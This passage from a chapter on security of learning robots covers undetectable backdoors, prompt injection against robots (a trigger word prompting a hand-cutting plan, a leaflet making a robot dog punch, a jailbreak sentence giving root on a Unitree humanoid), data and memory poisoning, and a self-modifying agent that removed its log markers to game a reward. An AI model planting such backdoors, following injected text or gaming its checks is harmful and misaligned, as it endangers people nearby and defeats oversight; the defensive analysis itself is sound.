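Signature checks don't detect any of these attacks, because the backdoor is already in the weights when the publisher signs them, and the robot maker then signs the fine-tuned version. If a publisher is later found to have been compromised, a maker with signed records can still use them to find every robot that uses a model from that source.

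### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Even a careful maker that tests a model for backdoors before signing it may still miss some. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that no efficient test exists for some backdoors, provided that certain cryptographic problems are as hard as experts believe.

Their first construction uses a digital signature scheme, the same tool that protects firmware. Let f be an honest model. The attacker creates a pair of keys and builds a second model f′:

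f′(x) = the output the attacker wants, if x contains a valid signature on the rest of x

f′(x) = f(x) for every other input

In a camera image, the signature could be in the lowest bits of the pixels, where nobody would see it. Suppose a tester can try any inputs he likes on the model but can't look inside it. He notices a difference between f and f′ only if he finds an input with a valid signature, which means forging one. More exactly, for every efficient test T,

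|Pr[T accepts f] − Pr[T accepts f′]| ≤ ε(n)

where n is the length of the key and ε(n) shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or any other fixed power of 1/n. As *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the only assumption is that one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that there are any, but almost all of cryptography depends on them, including the signatures on a robot's updates. If the assumption were false, a maker would have worse problems than backdoors.

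A tester who can read the weights of f′ might spot the part that checks signatures. The second construction stays hidden even from such a tester, but it works only for certain simple networks, in which the first layer consists of random numbers and only what comes after it is trained. The attacker draws these numbers so that they follow a hidden pattern along one secret direction. Shifting an input slightly in that direction changes the model's answer. The numbers look like ordinary random ones to anyone else.

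For one type of network, finding the pattern is as hard as a problem called continuous learning with errors (CLWE). *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this holds even if the tester has every weight and all the training data. For another type, according to *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (2026), the proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard. Sparse PCA is the problem of finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

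*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the second construction covers only single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution. The model in a robot is much more complicated. Later researchers extended the result to arbitrary networks using indistinguishability obfuscation, a technique that is still far too slow for practical use. So nobody has proved that a practical VLA model can hide a backdoor from someone who reads all its weights.

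The theorem also doesn't mean that every backdoor is undetectable. The mugs in the experiments above are ordinary objects, and a tester might happen to put the right one in front of the camera. In 2025 Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues also described ways to remove backdoors from some restricted kinds of model without detecting them first. But passing every test doesn't prove that a model from an untrusted source is clean, at least when the tester can't see inside it.

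### Words that act as commands

A language model receives its owner's instructions in much the same form as everything else it reads. Security researchers call it prompt injection when text from elsewhere gets the model to act against its owner's wishes.

The robot at Binghamton University that cut a model hand did so because researchers had trained its AI model to react to an extra word in a request. In *MuTRAP* (2025), by Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, presented as a conference paper in 2026, a large language model on a server plans the robot's actions. Each robot adds its own soft prompt, a small set of trained numbers that adapts the large model to a task such as kitchen work. The researchers put the backdoor only in the soft prompt. In a simulated household, the trigger word "herical" produced the plan to cut a hand every time. The researchers also tried up to 20 triggers at once.

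The attack did not alter the large model, so a signature on it would have been valid. A maker that signs only that model would miss an attacker who swaps the much smaller soft prompt. Signing both files doesn't help if the maker buys the soft prompt from a dishonest supplier. Van Wonderen (2026), in *How AI can hijack robots to attack users*, quotes a press release in which one of the researchers, Adnan Siraj Rakin, warned that many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may use a third party's.

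The security company VicOne demonstrated an attack that didn't use a trigger planted during training at a conference in Taiwan in 2026. According to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*, the company had trained a robot dog to take up a fighting pose when it saw a picture of a boxer and to draw a heart with its front legs when it saw a smiling woman. A researcher then placed a printed leaflet over the woman's picture, and the dog raised its front legs and punched. Some of the leaflet's words, in large bold type, were about fighting stances and detecting hostility.

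VicOne trained the model, designed the leaflet and sells the protection, and the report gives no success rate. The dog also seems to have had only two possible responses, so a few words about fighting may have been enough to change its choice without the model treating them as an order. The demonstration shows that printed text can change what a robot does, but not how often this would work on a commercial product. A signature check could not have prevented the attack, because the dog was running its maker's unmodified software. An envelope monitor would also allow a punch within the legs' normal speed unless it checked for people within reach.

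The Binghamton team's defence, *PROTEA* (2026), uses a language model to check each step of a plan before the robot carries it out. This could catch a plan to cut a hand, which a speed limit would miss. But the language model is itself a learned model and is not guaranteed to recognise every harmful plan.

*Skynet Starter Kit*, the summary of a December 2025 talk at the Chaos Communication Congress, describes how a single spoken or typed sentence got past the safety rules of the language agent on Unitree's humanoid robot. The researchers used the agent to run their own code with root access. Together with a flaw they had found in Unitree's cloud service, this gave them control of distant robots, including their cameras and speakers.

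Once that sentence had given the attackers root access, they no longer needed the model and could install ordinary malware. Secure boot could reject altered system files at the next start, but it would not stop someone from speaking the same sentence again. A more dependable fix is to run the agent in its own partition, without the right to start other programs, and to let it choose only from a fixed list of actions. An attacker might still trigger one of those actions at the wrong moment, such as a wave, but could not gain root access this way unless the partition had a flaw.

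## Systems that change their own behaviour after approval

A signature approves one exact file. Suppose the maker of the delivery robot tests a model, hashes its weights and signs the hash. If the robot then updates the weights by learning from a week of deliveries, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches. Secure boot can't distinguish a change made by the robot's own training program from one made by an attacker.

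Designers can deal with h₁ in three ways:

- The robot refuses h₁. It then returns to the old weights at every start and forgets what it learned.
- The robot sends the new weights to the maker, who tests and signs them. A model with 7 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 14 GB, so 10,000 robots that learn every night would send 140 TB a day, and the maker would have 10,000 different models to test.
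- The robot signs h₁ itself, with a key in its own hardware security module. This is quick, but the signature now proves only that something on this robot asked for it. Anyone who controls the training data or the local signing step gets bad behaviour with a valid signature.

Even with better cryptography, someone still has to find out whether the new weights are safe before the robot uses them.

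### Four kinds of change

How hard this is depends on what changes.

| Kind of change | Example | Does the maker's signature cover the change? | Who can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fleet retraining | A new driving model every few weeks | Yes, every release | Anyone whose data reaches the maker |
| On-device weight updates | An arm that improves its grip overnight | No, or only a local signature does | People near the robot, malware on it |
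| Stored memory or skills | A note about a customer's gate, a movement the owner taught | No, the robot treats it as data | Users, visitors, authors of documents |
| Self-written code | A script that a language model writes for a new task | No, only the program that runs the script | Anyone whose words reach the model |

Fleet retraining works well with code signing. A standards document in GlobalSpec's catalogue calls it offline learning, in which the machine may collect data during use, but its learning function is off and a retrained model arrives as a new version of the system. In online learning, the machine keeps adapting while it works.

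A language model's behaviour depends on the text it reads as well as on its weights, so a false note in stored memory can change what the robot does while the weights stay the same and h₀ still matches. The documents that owners can upload to the chatbot of Unitree's G1 humanoid are one such memory.

Code that a system writes for itself gets around a list of approved programs in a similar way. The list may contain the hash of the Python interpreter, which runs many of these scripts. The interpreter is then approved, and the script is only a file that it reads. Google researchers had a language model write such scripts for a robot arm as early as 2022, in *Code as Policies*.

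### Robots that learned in 2025 and 2026

Most public examples are of fleet retraining. In November 2025 the American company Physical Intelligence presented π*₀.₆, a model that it trains on its robots' own attempts and on corrections from people who take over when a robot goes wrong. The company reported that this more than doubled the robots' output on some of the hardest tasks, including making espresso. The robots collect the data, but the training happens in batches elsewhere. 1X, which makes the household humanoid Neo, described a similar loop in January 2026, in which video from its robots is used to train a shared model.

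Learning at the customer's site is rarer. The Chinese robot maker AgiBot announced in November 2025 that its robots had used reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) on a pilot production line at the electronics company Longcheer. AgiBot says a new skill took tens of minutes to train instead of weeks. In June 2025, Google released Gemini Robotics On-Device, a model that runs on the robot itself, to selected testers. A customer's engineers can adapt it to a new task with 50 to 100 demonstrations, which produces weights that Google has never tested.

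Makers seldom publish how their machines update themselves, so there are probably more cases than are publicly known. The known cases suggest that local weight updates were still the exception.

### Poisoning the lessons

An attacker who can influence the data a machine learns from can change its behaviour without breaking into it. Researchers have studied this most closely in federated learning, where each device trains on its own data and sends only the change in its weights to a server, which averages the changes. This keeps camera images on the device, but it also means that nobody at the manufacturer sees the training data.

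Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, exploited the averaging. If m devices report in a round, the shared weights go from G to

G′ = G + (1/m) · Σ(Lᵢ − G)

where Lᵢ are the weights that device i reports. An attacker who wants the result to be X reports

L = G + m · (X − G)

Late in training, the changes from honest devices are small and roughly cancel out, so the average comes out close to the attacker's model, X. One device in one round gave the shared model a backdoor that at first worked on every test. In an image-recognition experiment, attackers who used this method with 1% of the devices did as well as attackers who controlled 20% but could only feed them bad data. In a word-prediction experiment with 80,000 participants, eight devices (0.01%) were enough for the backdoor to reach 50% accuracy.

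A cap on the size of each reported change defeats the multiplication by m. Sun, Kairouz and colleagues found in 2019 that such caps, combined with a little random noise, held off the attack without making the model much worse. A year later, *Attack of the Tails* by Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues showed that an attack could get past the caps by targeting rare inputs. The model learned to label Southwest Airlines aircraft as trucks, and the honest devices had almost no pictures of these aircraft to correct the error.

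Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues argued in 2022 that papers on such attacks assume the attacker controls an unrealistically large share of the devices. In a system of millions of phones, they considered at most 0.1% plausible, and simple defences worked well at that level. However, they studied attacks that make a model worse in general, and backdoors are harder to notice. Their argument is also weaker for robots because fleets are small. An attacker needs 1,000 phones to control 0.1% of a million, but only one robot to control the same share of a fleet of 1,000, and can buy that robot.

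The number of planted examples may matter more than their share of the training data. In October 2025 Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents were enough to make language models produce gibberish in response to a trigger phrase. The number was about the same for a model with 600 million weights as for one with 13 billion, although the larger one was trained on over 20 times as much text. If robot models behave similarly, which nobody has established, the extra data from a larger fleet would not make it harder to poison the training data.

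When a robot learns alone, no data from other robots dilutes the bad examples it receives. A neighbour who meets a delivery robot every morning could supply much of what it learns about his street. A few examples can be enough to change a model. In 2023, Qi, Zeng and colleagues removed most of the safety behaviour of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then a current OpenAI model, by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents. They also found that ordinary, well-meant fine-tuning weakened the safety behaviour somewhat, so a system that changes itself can become less safe without an attacker.

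#### False memories and removed alarms

*AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) attacked the memories of three agents based on language models, including one that plans a car's movements by looking up similar situations from past drives. The researchers planted false entries that made up less than 0.1% of each memory. When a request contained the attack's trigger, the agents retrieved a false entry about 82% of the time, and the attack achieved its full effect about 63% of the time. Without the trigger, performance fell by less than 1%. The driving agent was tested only on recorded data and in simulation.

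That attack assumes the attacker can write to the memory. In 2025, Dong and colleagues showed with an attack called MINJA that asking questions may be enough. Their attacker was an ordinary user of an agent that stores its conversations and reuses them for other users. More than 95% of the attempts planted a false record, and these records later misled the agent in most of the targeted cases. A household robot that remembers what everyone tells it has the same weakness if it doesn't separate the owner's instructions from a visitor's.

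Self-written code can also disable a check on a system's behaviour without an attacker. The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a programming agent that rewrites its own code and keeps the versions that score well. It raised its score on a test of real software repairs from 20% to 50%. In a side experiment, the researchers used special markers in its log to detect when it made up the results of tools it hadn't run, and rewarded it for stopping. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers. A robot that can rewrite the code containing its software alarm could remove the alarm in the same way.

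No one appears to have published an attack of this kind on a robot that learns in a customer's home or factory. The measured rates come from image classifiers, language models and software agents, so a physical robot could be easier or harder to mislead.

### How far acceptance tests reach

Since a signature can't judge new weights, the judgement falls to tests. Suppose a maker runs n independent trials and sees no failure. If the true chance of failure is p, a clean run has the probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest p that the result doesn't rule out at 95% confidence:

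(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 10,000 clean trials, the maker can say that the robot probably fails less than 3 times in 10,000. That is useful for minor errors, such as leaving a parcel at the wrong door, but far too little for the worst accidents. Carmakers' target for hardware is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, and a maker would need 300 million hours without a failure to show by testing alone that a learned driver meets it. A fleet of 10,000 robots working ten hours a day would take more than eight years to log those hours, and strictly speaking the count starts again with every new set of weights. If each robot learns by itself, the maker can't pool the fleet's hours, because no two robots run the same model.

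The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use, and an attacker makes sure that they don't. Take a backdoor that opens only when 20 yes-or-no features of the scene have the right values. There are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations, and the chance that 10,000 random tests include the right one is

1 − (1 − 2⁻²⁰)^10,000 ≈ 0.95%

It takes about 3.1 million random tests to have a 95% chance of finding a 20-bit trigger, and about 3.3 trillion for a 40-bit trigger. An attacker who knows the right combination can show it to the robot on the street and cause the failure whenever he wants, even if it occurs only once in a million random scenes.

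Automatic approval lets an attacker keep trying. A harmful update that fails in one of every 10,000 random scenes has a 37% chance of passing 10,000 trials. If the attacker submits five such versions and each faces new trials, the chance that at least one passes is about 90%. The robot or its maker therefore has to count rejected updates and halt learning after a few.

Testers can search systematically instead of at random. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) wants applicants to show that they have covered all the conditions for which they designed a system. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), the agency suggests dividing these conditions into boxes and checking the data and the model's stability in each. Dividing speed, light and rain into ten steps each gives 1,000 boxes. Ten such quantities give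 10 billion, and a camera image has millions of pixels, each of which is a separate quantity. The paper calls proving completeness a significant engineering hurdle, and after each update the maker must work out how much of the proof still holds.

### Containing a learner

The simplest remedy is to freeze the weights and change them only through signed releases. This restores the full protection of code signing, but it does not prevent poisoned data from entering the maker's own retraining. If the robot keeps free-form notes in memory, those notes can still change its behaviour while the weights stay fixed.

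If the robot must adapt locally, the maker can limit how much. A cap on the change in the weights sounds natural but guarantees little, because behaviour doesn't follow the size of the change: in the experiments on OpenVLA, three flipped bits were enough to make the robot fail every time. A cap on the output is easier to reason about. The signed model proposes a command u₀, the local learner a correction Δ, and the robot carries out

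u = u₀ + clip(Δ, −c, c)

where clip cuts the correction off at ±c. If c is 0.2 m/s for speed and 2° for heading, the learner can adjust for worn wheels or a sloping pavement but can't order a sprint. Small errors still add up. A robot driving at 1.5 m/s and pointing 2° too far towards the kerb moves about half a metre sideways in 10 seconds, unless the signed model notices and steers back. The program that does the clipping must also be out of the learner's reach.

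Staged release, in which a few robots get a new model before the rest, suits fleet retraining. Suppose a new model has a fault that appears on average once in 500 hours of driving, and 100 of 10,000 robots get the model first. If those robots drive a total of 1,000 hours a day, the maker should see about two failures on the first day, with a 14% chance of seeing none. A week of driving would almost certainly reveal the fault, but a backdoor that stays inactive until triggered would still get through.

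If something goes wrong, the robot can return to the last signed weights. Rollback protection normally blocks old versions, so the maker can give the weights their own version number, separate from the software that has to stay current, and mark one tested set as the permitted fallback. The robot must also discard the memory and training examples collected since those weights were installed, or it may learn the same bad behaviour again the following night.

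Attestation tells the maker what a robot is running. In the usual scheme a TPM or similar chip holds a register R that software can't set freely, only extend:

R ← H(R ‖ x)

where x is the hash of the next file and H the hash function. The chip signs R on request, and the maker recomputes it from the robot's list of files. Malware that starts later can't erase an earlier entry, because it would have to find an input that turns R back. For a frozen model the maker compares x with h₀. For a learned model there is nothing to compare it with, so the report proves that the weights are h₁ without showing whether h₁ is any good. Logging the training data and the random numbers as well would let the maker repeat the training and see whether it leads to h₁. That would expose malware that swapped the weights, though not poisoned data, and many graphics processors don't reproduce a long calculation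 bit for bit.

An envelope monitor checks the robot's commands without judging whether h₁ is good, so its guarantee is the same for h₀, h₁ and any later version, much as in the Simplex architecture. The guarantee holds only if the learner can't alter the monitor's program, limits or sensors. A robot that could learn its own speed limit from experience would lose it. When the limits have to change, for instance because a robot has learned to carry heavier parcels and needs longer to brake, the change should be made in a release signed with a separate key. For a robot that moves among people, the monitor is probably the most valuable of these measures, because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising the attack.

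For memory and code, the remedies are closer to ordinary computer security. The robot can record who told it each thing and let only the owner's entries influence its actions, and it can run the scripts it writes in a restricted partition. These measures keep the robot from treating a passer-by's remark as a command, but they don't prevent the owner's account from being misused.

### The cost of freezing

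A system that stays fixed after approval can't correct its own errors. Suppose a city installs a new kind of bollard and each delivery robot there misjudges one a week. If there are 10,000 robots and the maker takes 12 weeks to release a retrained version, the fleet will make 120,000 mistakes before the update arrives. A robot that learned on the spot might make two or three mistakes instead of 12.

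A central software update doesn't always fix a fault at the first attempt. Waymo recalled its driverless software in December 2025 because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses, and the school district in Austin, Texas, reported further cases after an earlier update meant to solve the problem. Every taxi had the same fault at the same time, but one working update repairs them all. With local learning, each car would have had to encounter a school bus, make the mistake and detect it.

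Machines also change physically. Motors wear, lenses get scratched and grippers lose their rubber, so a model that was accurate in the factory slowly becomes less accurate. Engineers have long handled much of this with calibration, which adjusts a few numbers within fixed limits. A learned correction with a cap is a more capable form of calibration, and for most robots it seems better than either freezing everything or letting all the weights change.

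Freezing the weights also creates a security risk. If a maker discovers that an object causes its model to fail, attackers can use that object until every robot has the new release, which can take months for industrial machines. A maker who freezes the weights therefore needs a quick and tested way to replace them.

### Five regulatory answers

Regulators have met this problem separately in factories, hospitals, aircraft and cars.

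| Rules | Machines | How they treat change after approval | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Machinery Regulation | Robots and other machinery | Learning stays within a defined task and space | Applies from 20 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | High-risk AI systems | Makers must control feedback loops and poisoning | Law, with duties starting in stages |
| FDA change control plans | Medical devices in the US | Changes approved in advance need no new application | In use |
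| EASA guidance | Aviation | Only models frozen at approval | Guidance, with a first set of rules proposed |
| UN Regulation 185 | Driverless vehicles | A safety case, then monitoring in service | Open to objections |

#### Machinery in the EU

The Machinery Regulation comes closest to prescribing an envelope monitor. Under its safety annex, a machine with "self-evolving behaviour" must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at any time. The machine's software-based safety systems must also record data on their decisions, which the maker must keep for a year. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* points to another new duty, "protection against corruption", which makes resistance to tampering part of machine safety.

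When a machine uses machine learning for a safety function, its maker can no longer assess it alone. The European Parliament's summary lists six categories of machinery that need an outside assessor, and two of them concern self-evolving behaviour: safety components sold separately, and machines with such systems built in. A learned person detector that stops a robot arm could need outside assessment. A delivery robot that uses a learned model only to plan its route, and a simple lidar program for emergency stops, probably would not. The rule therefore gives makers a commercial reason to avoid using machine learning for safety functions.

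But the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The testing company Intertek (2025), which sells assessments, asks whether the term covers only systems that go on learning after sale, or also models that stopped learning after development, as most AI in use has. The Law Society of Ireland reads the wording as covering AI-based safety systems generally. Under that reading, a detector that no longer learns needs the same outside assessment as one that keeps retraining, so a maker gains less by stopping it from learning. *The new European Machinery Regulation*, from Germany's federal institute for occupational safety (BAuA), leaves the detail to harmonised standards and national provisions.

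#### The AI Act

Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning, which is the manipulation of training data or pre-trained components. If a system continues to learn after sale, its developers must also limit the risk that biased outputs influence what it learns next. For example, a robot might avoid a street after one false alarm and so never collect evidence that the street is safe.

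The article sets aims but no numerical thresholds, such as what share of poisoned data a system must withstand or how many tests are enough. Under Article 43, a maker can describe future changes during the first assessment, and changes that stay within that description don't require a new assessment. These requirements apply to cars and aircraft only indirectly, through their own EU rules.

#### Medical devices in the US

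The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has worked out in the most detail how to approve changes in advance. Under a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer can make changes that the agency authorised with the original application (Ropes & Gray, 2024). The law firm considers this particularly useful for devices designed to evolve. The FDA completed its guidance on these plans in December 2024, adding a section on version control (RAPS, 2024). The current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025. According to National Law Review, such plans are needed because AI may by design require repeated adjustment.

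A plan has three parts: the changes, the method for making and testing them, and an assessment of their effects. For a surgical robot that recognises tissue, it might allow retraining for a new camera if accuracy on a fixed set of images stays above 95%. The guidance can also cover automatic changes and changes that differ from one hospital to the next.

The FDA approves a procedure that turns h₀ into h₁ and accepts any result that passes the agreed tests. The scheme is therefore only as good as those tests. Poisoned weights that score 96% on the fixed images would pass, and an attacker who knew the images could design weights to do so. Keeping part of the test set secret and off the device would make this harder.

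#### Aviation

Aviation regulators have mostly declined to approve systems that keep learning in service. EASA's March 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that are "frozen" at approval and excludes online learning, as the first issue did in 2021. The agency also said it would initially not accept even frozen models trained on labelled examples in items at the two highest assurance levels for aircraft, which are for functions whose failure could be catastrophic or nearly so.

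EASA (2026) has since proposed a third issue, released in June, that widens the scope to reinforcement learning and "advanced automation", where a person may be absent during the operation. Reinforcement learning doesn't imply learning in flight, since a model can learn by trial and error in a simulator and then stay fixed. The agency's first proposed rules on AI, from November 2025, exclude online learning systems, according to *How EASA is Building Trustworthy AI for Safer Skies* on 120magl, a blog for drone pilots. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the agency had yet to answer the comments on those proposed rules, and that a second proposal would adapt the framework to each area of aviation.

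At a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities that month, EASA (2026) said AI systems may be sensitive to model updates, as well as to cyber threats and poor data. It asked authorities to find out how an operator would detect declining performance after deployment. The exclusion is the safest of the five answers, and it is practical in aviation because aircraft, unlike household robots, already have engineers, workshops and scheduled checks through which they can receive new versions.

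#### Driverless vehicles

The rules for driverless vehicles that a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026 rely heavily on evidence from the road. A manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk, run a safety management system, and monitor and report on its vehicles in service, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, one of the drafting group's chairs said the rules depend more on these elements than on fixed tests with a pass mark.

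Monitoring after approval makes sense for a model that changes every few weeks, because a vehicle that passed a fixed test in January may be running different weights by March. Monitoring also catches faults that testers didn't anticipate, but only after they occur, and a backdoor produces no fault to report until someone triggers it. UN Regulation 156, on software updates, requires makers to keep track of the versions they install, so it fits signed fleet releases better than a car that retrains itself overnight.

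The driverless rules are also still provisional. The United Nations (2026) received the draft of Regulation 185 on 28 July, and governments have six months from the official notice to object, so it can't count as adopted before late January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group has asked for permission to prepare at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts by January 2029. A separate UN text on AI in road vehicles dates from 2024. According to GlobalAutoRegs, its drafters changed its title from "resolution" to "guidance document" because the text wasn't mature enough, and Canada and the European Commission preferred to leave it unendorsed while the technology was still changing.
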